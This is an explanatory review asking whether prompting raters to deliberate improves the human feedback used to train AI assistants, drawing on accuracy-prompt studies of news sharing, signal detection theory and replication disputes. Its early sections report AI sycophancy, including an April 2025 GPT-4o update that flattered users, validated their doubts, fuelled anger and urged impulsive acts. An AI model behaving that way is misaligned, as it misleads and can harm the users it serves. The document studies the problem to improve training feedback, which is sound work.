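# Does prompting people to deliberate improve their feedback on AI outputs?

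## How human feedback trains AI, and how deliberation might improve it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are trained partly on people's judgments of their answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the one they prefer, or an ordinary user clicks a thumbs-up, and the developer uses many such judgments to adjust the model. A known weakness of this method is that people sometimes prefer an answer that is wrong or that just agrees with them, and a model trained on those choices tends to produce more such answers.

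Psychologists who study false news have found a similar problem. People share headlines on social media that they would recognise as false if they stopped to think, and short reminders about accuracy can make them share fewer. Such reminders take almost no effort to add, so it makes sense to ask whether they would also improve the judgments that train AI. Here, a rater is anyone who judges AI outputs, including paid workers and users who volunteer feedback, and a deliberation prompt is any request or design meant to make a person think more before judging.

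### From a rater's choice to a model's habits

Suppose a shop owner tells an assistant that sales fell by 50% last year and rose by 50% this year, and asks for a cheerful line for the staff newsletter saying that sales are back where they started. In one possible answer, the assistant points out that sales are still 25% below where they started (100 falls to 50, then rises to 75) and offers a line about a strong recovery. In another, it congratulates the owner on a complete comeback and writes the requested line.

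Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses choices between two such answers to train a model. The developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text, and has usually trained it further on examples of good answers. The model writes both replies to the shop owner, and a rater picks one. The question, the two replies and the rater's choice make up one item of preference data. The developer uses many thousands of these items to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer. It is fitted so that a wider gap between two answers' scores corresponds to a larger share of raters preferring the higher-scoring one. In the reinforcement learning step, the first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

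If the rater picks the congratulatory answer, the data include the choice but not the reason for it. One such mistake hardly matters among thousands of sound choices. But if raters make it often, praise and agreement become good predictors of which answer wins, and the reward model gives higher scores to answers that contain them. Reinforcement learning can then train the AI to praise and agree with users even on questions that no rater saw.

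Something like this seems to have happened in a live product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive acts, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". But the company had made several changes at once and believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, so the effect of the clicks alone is unclear.

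Reward no longer comes only from human choices. In AI feedback, a model replaces the human rater, sometimes judging by a list of written principles. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) says the motive is that human labelling is hard to scale. For mathematics and programming, developers can have a computer check the result and reward correct answers directly, but *RubricHub* (2026) points out that this works only where the task has a clear right answer. Elsewhere, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two dominant kinds of supervision are preferences and rubrics (lists of criteria for a good answer). In the newsletter request, a program could check the arithmetic but could hardly judge whether the correction was tactful.

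It is hard to establish how much AI training depends on human judgments in 2026. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers rely heavily on RLHF but disclose little about the process. What they do disclose is consistent with this. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of Gemini's training. Neither company gives proportions. In *Position*, a paper critical of how the field treats preference data, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) concede that such data may come to matter less as other rewards spread, but argue that they remain central in safety training, personalization and evaluation. Better ratings would therefore improve one part of training,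 but outsiders cannot tell how large that part is.

### What counts as sycophancy

The congratulation to the shop owner is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user in a way that sacrifices truth or sound judgment. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular narrower definition, which covers answers that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a test with three conditions. The user must state or imply a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves. The answer must shift towards it. The shift must also make the answer less truthful, weaken its independent reasoning or leave out needed correction. Under this test, warmth alone does not count as sycophancy, nor does agreeing with a user who is right.

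On this wider definition, an answer can be sycophantic without containing a false statement. For example, an assistant that cheers on a furious resignation letter may get every fact right. Researchers use the word loosely, as *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) argues. This matters in practice because a reminder to check whether statements are true could help a rater catch the newsletter error, but gives the rater no particular reason to mark down the cheering.

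### Kinds of deliberation prompt

Deliberation prompts vary considerably in how much effort they require. The lightest is the accuracy prompt, a short message or question that draws attention to whether content is true. In the news experiments, it is often unrelated to the items that follow. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) describes asking people to rate the accuracy of one politically neutral headline at the start of a session, or asking how important it is to them to share only accurate news. For a rater, the equivalent might be a question above the two answers about whether each statement in them is correct.

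Friction is a step that slows an action, such as a choice button that stays grey for ten seconds. A second look is a request to review an earlier judgment and revise it if necessary. A demand for written reasons makes raters explain their choice. In discussion, several raters compare their judgments and may change them.

These five measures do different things. An accuracy prompt directs raters' attention to accuracy but adds almost no time. Friction adds time without directing their attention, so a rater may spend the ten seconds on the tone of a wrong answer. A second look gives raters another chance to notice something, but they may now want to defend their first decision. Having to write reasons makes it awkward to choose on a vague good feeling, although people can also write a respectable reason for a bad choice. Discussion is the only measure that can readily bring in knowledge the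 rater lacked, since another rater may have it.

### Three sources of rater error

Whether any of this helps depends on why the rater chose the wrong answer. There are at least three possibilities, and they need short names because the evidence on each is different:

- Inattention: the rater could spot the fault but does not attend to it. Anyone who can halve 50 can catch the shop owner's mistake, but a rater who is reading for tone may never do the sum.
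- Inability: the rater lacks the knowledge or the time to spot the fault. If the question had concerned tax depreciation or the dose of a medicine, many raters could not have said which answer was right, however hard they thought.
- Liking: the rater notices the fault and prefers the answer anyway, perhaps because the correction seems pedantic.

The scheme adapts one from research on news. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) compared three explanations for why people share false headlines: inattention to accuracy, confusion about what is accurate, and a preference for other things over accuracy. To estimate how much each contributed, they ran an experiment with 710 Americans. One group said only whether they would share each headline, while the other judged each headline's accuracy immediately before deciding. The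 second group shared fewer false headlines, and the researchers attributed the difference to inattention. They attributed the remaining sharing of false headlines to confusion when people had rated the headline accurate and to preference when people had rated it inaccurate. Inattention accounted for 51.2% of the sharing of false headlines (95% confidence interval 38.4% to 62.0%), confusion for 33.1% and preference for 15.8%.

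Nobody should carry those percentages over to raters. The false headlines in these surveys were mostly blatant, and the faults in a modern assistant's answers often are not, so inability probably has a larger share. What does carry over is the reasoning about which errors a reminder can reach. Pennycook and Rand set it out as a formula for the value a person sees in sharing an item. Cut down to two considerations, and applied to a rater's view of an answer, it reads:

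value = −a₁ × β₁ × F + a₂ × β₂ × C

F is 1 if the answer is false and 0 if it is not, and C is 1 if the answer is pleasantly agreeable and 0 if it is not. The βs stand for how much the rater cares about falsehood and about agreeableness. The as stand for attention: each is 1 if the rater has that consideration in mind at the moment of choosing, and 0 otherwise. (In the original there are many considerations, and a person can hold only a few of them in mind at once.)

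A rater with β₁ = 3 and β₂ = 2 cares more about truth than about flattery. The correction to the shop owner is neither false nor flattering, so its value is 0. If the rater considers both falsehood and flattery, the congratulation is worth −3 + 2 = −1, and the rater picks the correction. If the rater doesn't consider falsehood, a₁ is 0, the congratulation is worth 2, and the rater picks it instead. This second case is inattention, which an accuracy prompt addresses by making a₁ more likely to be 1.

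If the rater cannot see the mistake, F is 0, because F measures the fault as the rater perceives it. The congratulation is then worth 2 whether or not the rater has accuracy in mind. A rater who sees the mistake but hardly minds it, with β₁ = 1, scores the congratulation −1 + 2 = 1 with full attention. The prompt changes neither result. Some evidence from news sharing is consistent with this. Pennycook and Rand report that accuracy prompts reduce sharing most for the headlines that people find least plausible, which are the ones they can already tell are false. Pennycook and colleagues also found that their prompt did not change people's answers about the importance of accurate sharing, as we would expect if it shifts attention without changing the βs.

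Errors that raters make through haste are easier to fix than errors they make through missing knowledge. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, people judged 72.7% of headlines correctly at their own pace and 69.6% under time pressure. Friction might therefore help raters who hurry, but this result doesn't show that raters who already take their time would benefit from more time. Missing knowledge calls for a better-informed rater, or help from a colleague or a tool.

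Liking is harder to classify, because choosing an answer for its appeal is not always an error. It is an error when a paid rater has been told to put correctness first and picks a charming but incorrect answer. But a user who gives the same answer a thumbs-up has truthfully reported liking it, and the error is in treating that click as a measure of quality.

The scheme also assumes that there is a fault to find. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters may have no settled preference to report on questions about values, and they found inconsistent scores even among raters who passed attention checks. If a rater has no settled preference, more thought might make their answer steadier or might only change it.

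Another reason to expect accuracy prompts to help less in rating than in sharing is that raters have at least been asked which answer is better, while someone scrolling through a social media feed has no particular reason to think about truth. Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, found that people's answers tracked accuracy better when they were asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, they would share a claim than when they were asked whether they would consider sharing it. The framing made no such difference when the question was already about accuracy. By analogy, an accuracy prompt should help little when raters are already told to "choose the more accurate answer", but it may help a lot when they are asked only "which do you prefer?"

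### Better judgment or more suspicion

There are two ways a prompt can reduce the number of false answers that raters accept. It can improve discernment, which is how much more often a person accepts or shares true content than false content. Or it can shift response bias, which is a general readiness to accept or reject content whether or not it is true. Someone who becomes suspicious of everything will accept fewer falsehoods without getting better at spotting them.

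Signal detection theory, which engineers devised for picking out a signal from noise and psychologists later took up, separates the two. Its measure of the ability to tell true from false is d′ (read "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of correct answers accepted) − z(share of false answers accepted)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, higher proportions are positive and lower ones are negative. A companion measure, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It measures the person's threshold for accepting, and is negative when they lean towards accepting and positive when they lean towards rejecting.

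A rater might accept 80% of correct answers and 40% of false ones. Huang and Ferreira (2020) use the same percentages in an example about judging sentences in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*. There, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, which gives a d′ of 1.095. After a prompt, the rater might accept 70% of correct answers and 28% of false ones.

| | Before the prompt | After the prompt |
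|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 80% | 70% |
| False answers accepted | 40% | 28% |
| Gap in percentage points | 40 | 42 |
| d′ | 1.095 | 1.107 |
| c | −0.29 | +0.03 |

The rater accepts 12 fewer of every 100 false answers, but also 10 fewer of every 100 correct ones. Because d′ stays at about 1.1, the rater has become stricter without getting better at telling true answers from false ones.

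The gap in percentage points, which sharing studies often report as discernment, measures ability less reliably than d′ because it depends partly on how readily a rater accepts answers in general. A very trusting rater with the same d′ of 1.095 who accepts 95% of correct answers will accept about 71% of false ones, a gap of only 24 points. If that rater becomes warier, the gap widens even if the rater gets no better at telling correct answers from false ones.

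This happens with real interventions such as Bad News, an online game in which people play a fake-news producer to learn the techniques such producers use. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed the available data and found that, in all but two cases, the game made people more willing to call news false without making them better at telling which news was false.

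The distinction matters more for RLHF than for social media because much preference data comes from forced choices, in which the rater has to pick one of two answers. Suppose the rater picks whichever answer seems more correct. Suspicion that makes both answers seem less correct by the same amount doesn't change the choice. In the standard model, when one answer is correct and the other false, the chance of picking the correct one is the proportion of the bell curve that lies below d′/√2. For the rater in the table, the prompt raises the share of falsehoods rejected by twelve percentage points, but it raises the chance of picking the correct answer only from 78.1% to 78.3%.

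Perception researchers have long used forced choice for this reason. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) report in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* that most laboratories prefer it to yes-or-no questions because it largely avoids the problem of how much evidence people need before saying yes, though they cite critics who doubt that it does so completely. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes that people making forced choices may also favour whichever item is in a certain position. A rater may therefore lean towards the answer on the left.

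Some of the effect of accuracy prompts in sharing studies may therefore have no counterpart in preference data. How much is uncertain, but it is surely not the whole effect. In two of their experiments, Pennycook and colleagues found that a prompt reduced the sharing of false headlines and left the sharing of true ones about the same, whereas general suspicion would have reduced both. Not all feedback is a forced choice, either. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, and a warier user would presumably click it less often for good and bad answers alike.

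Suspicion of one kind of answer does not cancel out when raters compare it with another kind. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* lists myside bias, the readiness to believe what suits one's own side, separately from a low bar for belief in general, and a bias of that sort can decide a choice between two answers. A prompt that made raters wary of flattery in particular would lead them to choose the blunter answer in some pairs. That would improve feedback on the shop owner's newsletter, but worsen it wherever the user was right and the agreeable answer was correct.

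## Survey experiments on accuracy prompts and news sharing

Most of what psychologists know about accuracy prompts comes from online surveys that ask people which news headlines they would share. The prompts usually improve the answers a little. Researchers have argued since 2021 about how much they help, whom they help and why.

### The standard experiment

*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020), a study from the first months of the pandemic, became the usual reference point. Its participants, American adults who used Facebook or Twitter, each saw 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus, presented like Facebook posts with a picture and an opening sentence. The true headlines came from mainstream news outlets, and fact-checkers or health authorities had rejected the claims in the false ones. Participants used a six-point scale,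 from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", to rate how likely they would be to share each headline.

The control group went straight to the 30 headlines. The other group first saw one headline unrelated to COVID-19 and answered the question "To the best of your knowledge, is the above headline accurate?" The researchers presented this as a pretest. The intervention was only this question, which gave people no information about the 30 headlines and no instruction to judge them for accuracy.

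These studies calculate discernment by subtracting people's average willingness to share false headlines from their average willingness to share true ones, usually after converting the six-point scale to run from 0 to 1. With yes-or-no answers, someone who would share 9 of the 15 true headlines and 12 of the 15 false ones scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and someone who would share 9 true ones and 3 false ones scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

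These surveys ask people what they would share, but don't observe them sharing anything. Pennycook and colleagues defend this measure by noting that the headlines survey-takers say they would share do get more shares on Twitter. That supports using the surveys to gauge which headlines are popular, but it is weaker evidence that a prompt that changes people's survey answers also changes what they do.

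### A 10% fall and a 72% rise

The largest body of results comes from one research group. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, pooled 20 experiments that their group had run on 26,863 Americans between 2017 and 2020. After a prompt, people were 10% less willing to share false headlines than the control group was. Their willingness to share true headlines barely changed, and discernment rose by 72%.

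Those two percentages can describe the same result, as an invented example shows. Suppose people share 40% of true headlines with or without a prompt, and the prompt cuts their sharing of false ones from 35% to 31.5%. False sharing falls by a tenth, while the gap between true and false sharing grows from 5 percentage points to 8.5, a rise of 70%.

The real averages were close to this. On the scale from 0 to 1, willingness to share false headlines fell from 0.341 to 0.309, and willingness to share true ones rose from 0.396 to 0.404. The 72% increase in the gap between them is so large mainly because the control group was barely more willing to share true headlines than false ones. If someone shares 60% of true headlines and 20% of false ones, the gap is 40 points. Cutting their false sharing by a tenth, to 18%, widens the gap to 42 points, an increase of 5%. Raters who usually pick the better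 answer are presumably more like this person, so a developer should expect an improvement much smaller than 72% from them.

The improvement is at least in telling true items from false ones. If we treat the first set of invented figures as rates of accepting true and false items, d′, which measures this ability, rises from 0.13 to 0.23. In a forced choice between one true item and one false one, the share of correct choices would rise from 53.7% to 56.4%, whereas general suspicion would have produced almost no gain.

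Because Pennycook and Rand pooled only their own experiments, they could include every qualifying one, eleven of them unpublished, and analyse them all in the same way. Selective publication and flexible analysis therefore can't explain the result. But it may still depend on the particular headlines, samples and procedures their group used. The gain in discernment also varied considerably between experiments.

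### Which prompts and which people

The most common prompt was to rate a single neutral headline, and it was among the weaker ones. Other prompts included a question about how important it is to share only accurate news, a 30-second video, a short list of tips for spotting false news, and a statement that most other people think accuracy is very important. Some groups got several of these together, or rated ten headlines instead of one.

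| Type of prompt | Fall in willingness to share false headlines | Rise in discernment |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one neutral headline | 8.2% | 59.6% |
| Prompts without any headline to rate | 11.0% | 70.9% |
| Headline rating repeated or combined with other prompts | 16.5% | 100.8% |

The combined prompts look about twice as effective as the single headline when measured by discernment. Pennycook and Rand caution that the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the rows draw on different sets of experiments. It still suggests that the lightest prompt achieves only part of the possible gain. In their review of the field, Pennycook and Rand highlight a longer exercise that doubled discernment, in which people judged four headlines and learned after each one whether they had been right. Telling people that others value accuracy did little, perhaps because it also makes them think about what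 others want.

Accuracy prompts improved discernment more among people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, than in samples that resembled the American public more closely, where the gain was 0.030 on the scale from 0 to 1. In the more representative samples, the gain was larger for older people. In both kinds of sample, it was larger for people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, but even people who got every puzzle wrong became more discerning after a prompt. Gender and race made no reliable difference.

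Attentiveness made a bigger difference. Eight of the experiments contained attention checks, such as an instruction buried in a block of text to tick two particular boxes. About a third of participants failed most of the checks, and among them the prompt had no significant effect. Among the rest, discernment rose by 0.039. This comparison is less reliable than the main result because some of the checks came after the prompt, which could have affected who passed. Still, it suggests that in AI training, the raters a developer would most like to reach, those who click through without reading, may not read the prompt either.

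### Inattention and its rivals

Pennycook and Rand attribute these results to inattention. They argue that people scrolling through a feed are thinking about other things, such as how many likes a post has or which side it helps, and that a prompt brings their attention back to accuracy.

This view starts from a gap between what people believe and what they share. In the first of their COVID-19 studies, Pennycook and colleagues asked some of 853 adults whether each headline was accurate and the others whether they would consider sharing it. Answers for true and false headlines differed by 0.66 standard deviations on the accuracy question and 0.12 on the sharing question. For false headlines, 32.4% more people were willing to share them than rated them accurate.

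The wording effect that Bell and Buchner found explains part of this gap, since only the accuracy question began "To the best of your knowledge". But the kind of question had a much larger effect than the wording in their first experiment, which included 451 people, mostly students in Düsseldorf.

Conversely, Epstein and colleagues (2023) found that thinking about whether to share a headline makes people worse at judging whether it is true. If people rating AI outputs respond similarly, asking them which answer they like and, immediately afterwards, which is more accurate could make the second judgment worse. This is a guess by analogy, but it would be inexpensive to test.

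Two further results support the inattention explanation. Asking people at the start how funny or entertaining a headline was did not improve their later sharing, so the effect requires a question about accuracy. Prompts also strongly tended to work best on implausible headlines. Across 15 experiments with 357 headlines in total, the correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the prompt's effect on it was 0.77.

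Pennycook and Rand also argue from differences between experiments. Prompts helped most with the sets of headlines where people in the control group had been least discerning. If those people had shared false headlines because they couldn't tell which were true, prompts should have helped least with those sets. The argument is reasonable but indirect, because sets of headlines differ in many ways at once.

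People share some false claims because they believe them. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026) found that Chinese readers were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had misjudged whether it was true. The readers judged each item before saying whether they would share it, so they were probably already thinking about accuracy. A reminder to think about accuracy can't correct the mistakes they still made.

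#### Partisan motives

Osmundsen and colleagues (2021) put more weight on motives. They studied sharing on Twitter and concluded that partisans share news that suits their side mainly because they dislike the other party. On that view, people consider whether a story is useful to their side, so reminding them about accuracy doesn't address their reason for sharing it.

In *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024) studied 785 Facebook or Twitter users who reported sharing political news. Each participant played two rounds of a money game with a fictitious member of the opposing party, who gave them either $8 or nothing each time. Those who received money felt less hostile to the other party afterwards but were no less willing to share false headlines.

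That counts against hostility as the cause, though the game changed people's relative feelings about the two parties by only about 5 points, compared with about 14 in an earlier study with a similar game. Participants also strongly favoured their own side, rating congenial headlines roughly a full point higher than uncongenial ones on the six-point sharing scale, whether the headlines were true or false. The accuracy prompt, which half the participants also received, lowered their willingness to share false headlines by 0.07 of a point, a change too small to distinguish from zero by itself. If raters like agreeable answers as much as partisans like agreeable news, a prompt of this kind would have to counter a large bias.

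Changing what people gain from sharing may do more than accuracy prompts. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread* describes six experiments with 951 people that made social rewards and punishments depend on whether a post was true. Discernment improved considerably. This supports the view that motives matter, but it doesn't rule out inattention as an explanation, because rewarding people for truth also frequently reminds them of it.

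Some people may share false stories because they enjoy the disruption. Calianos and colleagues measured a trait called Need for Chaos, roughly a wish to see the political system torn down. The accuracy prompt improved discernment in the third of participants who scored lowest on it and had no measurable effect in the highest third. However, this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the many comparisons in the study.

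#### Habit

In *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (2023), Ceylan, Anderson and Wood proposed that frequent users share automatically. If paid raters also act out of habit after hundreds of comparisons in a week, prompting them to deliberate may not help much. In the study most relevant to prompts, 839 Mechanical Turk workers saw 16 headlines. Half of them judged the accuracy of every headline before deciding which to share, and the other half made the sharing decisions first. Ceylan and colleagues concluded that considering accuracy does not deter habitual sharers.

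In 2025, Handley-Miner and Metskas re-examined the data for Clearer Thinking's Transparent Replications project. In *Report #12*, they argue that the paper's conclusion doesn't follow. On average, discernment improved when people judged accuracy first. There was no sign in the analysis that the improvement differed for people with stronger habits, which is compatible with habitual sharers improving just as much as everyone else. They also found that one of the four questions about sharing habits had mistakenly asked about reading news, and that the paper's "weak habitual sharers" had a habit score below the scale's minimum.

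The reviewers collected no new data, so their review isn't a failed replication, and they accept that the finding could be true. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious many of the problems are. For now the habit account is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence that habit makes people immune to accuracy prompts.

#### Guessing what the experimenter wants

Participants who have just answered a question about accuracy might guess that the researchers want less false news shared, and share less of it to please them. Pennycook and Rand reply that telling people about others' high standards should create more of this pressure than asking them to rate one headline, yet it had no effect on discernment. They also cite a Twitter trial whose participants did not know they were in a study. When Calianos and colleagues asked people afterwards how important accuracy is in sharing news, those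 who had seen the prompt rated it no higher than the others did, although people trying to please the researchers would probably have rated it higher.

The correlation with perceived accuracy doesn't show whether participants were trying to please the researchers, because someone who wanted to look careful would also hold back the headlines that seemed most obviously false. A wish to please seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the survey evidence can't rule out that it contributed. This would matter less with paid raters, because a developer wants them to do what it asks. It wouldn't mind if a prompt worked by making its wishes clearer, as long as the raters then checked the answers.

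### The replication dispute

In the original COVID-19 experiment, the control group was more willing to share true headlines than false ones by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 in the prompted group. Pennycook and colleagues described this as nearly tripling discernment. The Center for Open Science, which runs large replication projects, later invited a team from Cambridge to repeat the experiment.

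Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, followed the original study closely but used a different survey panel and replaced the outdated headlines with new ones that the original researchers supplied. They planned to run a second stage only if the first showed no significant effect. The first stage had 701 participants, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters as large as the original. They found no significant effect at that stage (p = .67).

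The team then recruited 882 more people and analysed all 1,583 together. This time the prompted group was more discerning (p = .017). The difference between true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations with the prompt and 0.10 without it. Discernment was therefore 1.4 times as high with the prompt, compared with 2.8 times in the original study. Roozenbeek and colleagues estimated that the effect was about half its original size.

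The replication's main result was p = .017, but the researchers tested once, added people and tested again. This raises the risk of a false positive, and the replication plan included no correction for it. A simple and strict correction would halve the usual threshold from .05 to .025, which the main result still meets. A second analysis with slightly different software settings gave p = .026, which just misses, and a simpler comparison of participants' average scores gave p = .044. A Bayesian version of that comparison found that the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the prompt worked as if it did not, which counts as weak evidence. The replication is therefore better described as faint support for the prompt than as a success or a failure.

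Roozenbeek and colleagues also objected to how the original result was reported. The original team had predicted in advance that the prompt would reduce the sharing of false headlines, but they instead found more sharing of true ones. The published paper reported the gain in discernment without mentioning the original prediction. The replication did produce the predicted pattern, with less willingness to share false headlines and no significant change for true ones. The 2022 meta-analysis later showed the same pattern.

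The Cambridge team used the same questions and mostly the same headlines with a different panel, and found a noticeably smaller effect. This may be because people had grown warier of COVID-19 stories by then, since the replication's control group was more discerning than the original's. The result is a fair answer to Pennycook and Rand, who have argued that independent replication adds less to online survey research than to laboratory science because it isn't clear what a different group adds by running an identical survey.

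#### Do prompts work for Republicans?

Researchers next debated whether the effect depends on politics. In the replication, the prompt had a significant effect among Democrats but not among Republicans. The two effects did not differ significantly from each other, so this is only weak evidence of a partisan difference. In a 2022 letter in *Psychological Science*, Rathje, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and others argued from a meta-analysis that accuracy prompts have "little to no effect" on American conservatives. Pennycook and Rand found no significant difference by ideology in their own meta-analysis that year. They did find a smaller effect among Republicans on Mechanical Turk, but not in the more representative samples.

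The two camps then analysed the same data together in an adversarial collaboration. Martel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and ran 70 versions of the analysis, varying choices such as how to define a Republican, whom to exclude and which prompts to count. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 versions, but in half of them the improvement was significantly smaller than among Democrats or liberals. This partisan difference appeared for the single-headline prompt, which one team had named in advance as a critical test, but was not consistent across other prompts and definitions.

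Accuracy prompts cut the sharing of false headlines by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats, depending on the analysis (Fleischman, 2024, *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides*). Pennycook told Fleischman that the collaborating teams agreed there was a clear effect among Republicans, but did not really agree on whether it was smaller than among Democrats. Each team could point to analyses that supported its original position.

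The collaboration reanalysed existing experiments, apparently mostly those in the 2022 meta-analysis. It therefore settled a question about how to interpret those data, but did little to show whether other laboratories would find the same effect.

#### A later publication with older data

The experiment by Calianos and colleagues is one of the few further tests by a separate team. The team collected the data in May 2021 but did not publish the experiment in a journal until *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment* (Anderson, Byles and colleagues, 2026). It used the usual single-headline prompt. Among the 785 people who shared political news, discernment rose by 0.14 on the six-point scale (p < .05).

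On the scale from 0 to 1, the prompt's effect on discernment is about 0.028, close to the 0.034 that Pennycook and Rand found for the same prompt and roughly double the 0.015 in the Cambridge replication. But this estimate comes from a narrower sample than the team had planned. The planned sample included social media users who would share any kind of news, and in that sample the prompt had no effect on discernment. The team narrowed it to match earlier work, on the reasonable ground that people who never share political news are answering a hypothetical question. The result in the narrower sample is also not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

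Every independent test has reached significance only with some leniency in the analysis or its interpretation. A real but small effect would produce roughly this pattern too, because detecting a change of two or three hundredths of a scale takes thousands of participants, and few independent teams have recruited that many.

### Tests outside the United States

Nearly all of this work used American participants. Pennycook and Rand mention an experiment in 16 countries that found broadly similar effects, which were largest where people's sharing differed most from their judgments of accuracy. The inattention account predicts this pattern, because drawing attention to accuracy has the most room to improve sharing there.

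Other results are less encouraging. Among 1,049 people in Kyrgyzstan in early 2021, the single-headline prompt did not significantly affect the sharing of true or false headlines. In India and the United States that June, people who saw the prompt were slightly less willing to share false headlines about COVID-19 and its vaccines, but Bayesian tests showed weak or no evidence of an effect. The prompt did not increase the sharing of true headlines in any of the three countries.

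Though small, an experiment with Chinese high-school students is relevant to AI feedback because its prompt warned against a particular kind of appeal. In *Good news or bad news?*, Wang, Jin and Li (2025) had noticed that students preferred to share cheerful headlines, whether or not they were true. They then showed 40 students 20 cheerful headlines, half of them false. After the first ten, the students read a warning that false information is sometimes especially positive and appealing, and that they should examine such content carefully before sharing it.

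Willingness to share false headlines fell from 3.85 to 3.29 on the six-point scale, and willingness to share true ones fell from 3.80 to 3.44. The drop was larger for false headlines, but not significantly. In the signal detection analysis, the warning changed response bias but not d′, meaning that the students became more reluctant to share cheerful news but no better at telling which of it was true.

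Wang and colleagues consider the reduced sharing of true news an acceptable tradeoff, and perhaps it is for social media. The tradeoff would be worse in preference data, where a similar warning about flattery could lead raters to penalize correct answers that happen to agree with the user.

The experiment provides little evidence of how large such an effect would be. The warning always came halfway through, and no comparison group completed the second half without it, so boredom or practice could have caused part of the drop. Before the warning, the students were also as willing to share the false headlines as the true ones. If they couldn't tell them apart, paying more attention to accuracy would not have helped them choose the true ones.

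### Disagreements that remain

The two camps still disagree about whether prompts work less well for Republicans, and the size of the average effect is uncertain by a factor of about two. Three other open questions are probably more important for anyone considering using the method for AI feedback.

It is unclear how long the effect of an accuracy prompt lasts. In the eight experiments where Pennycook and Rand knew the order of the headlines, the gain in discernment was 0.065 over the first four headlines and 0.045 over the rest, but they found no significant decline across a session. In an exploratory analysis, Roozenbeek and colleagues saw hints that the effect was concentrated in the first several headlines. These sessions contained only 20 to 30 headlines. Pennycook and Rand see little reason to expect a one-off prompt to last long, because attention shifts so easily. A rater working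 through a long batch would presumably need reminding again.

The evidence also conflicts on whether accuracy prompts work better on attentive people. The 2022 meta-analysis found the largest effects among participants who passed the attention checks. In the Cambridge replication, participants who passed all three checks showed no significant effect. The effect in the replication also did not differ significantly by attentiveness, so the conflict may be noise from its smaller sample. But the two patterns would lead to different decisions about which raters to prompt.

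Finally, researchers don't know how well an effect on sharing carries over to other responses. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is more like a "like" than a share. In an experiment that mixed 24 headlines with 48 ordinary social posts, accuracy prompts slightly improved discernment in what people shared, but not in what they liked.

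## Friction and field trials on social platforms

In field trials on social platforms, researchers can measure what people actually post, rather than what they say they would share in a survey. But platform users can scroll past a prompt that a survey would put directly in front of them. Friction, such as an extra click or a required explanation, is harder to ignore, but it can also make people share less of everything without helping them choose better.

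### Accuracy messages as advertisements

In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) reported two randomized trials of accuracy messages shown as ads, one on Facebook and one on Twitter (now X).

Meta researchers ran the Facebook trial in early 2023 on 33,043,471 American users. Over three weeks, the treatment group saw an average of 3.2 accuracy messages in place of the ordinary advertisements shown to the control group. Some users got images with tips for thinking critically before sharing, some got a nine-second video urging them to "check for accuracy", and others got a message chosen at random from several, including a poll about how important accuracy is. The main outcome was whether a user shared any misinformation in the hour after the first message. A post counted as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of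 users or Meta's software had flagged it.

In the control group, 0.2125% of users shared misinformation in that hour. The messages lowered the rate by 0.0038 percentage points, a relative fall of 1.8%. For the roughly 16.5 million people in the treatment group, that means about 630 fewer sharers out of an expected 35,000. The effect came from the 6.5% of users who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, because the others shared almost none to begin with. Among the previous sharers, the rate fell from 2.19% to 2.13%, a relative fall of 2.6%.

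The researchers found no significant effect over the full three weeks. About 73% of the recent sharers in the control group shared some misinformation in that time, so someone who held back once probably shared some on another day. The researchers also found no significant effect when they counted posts instead of people.

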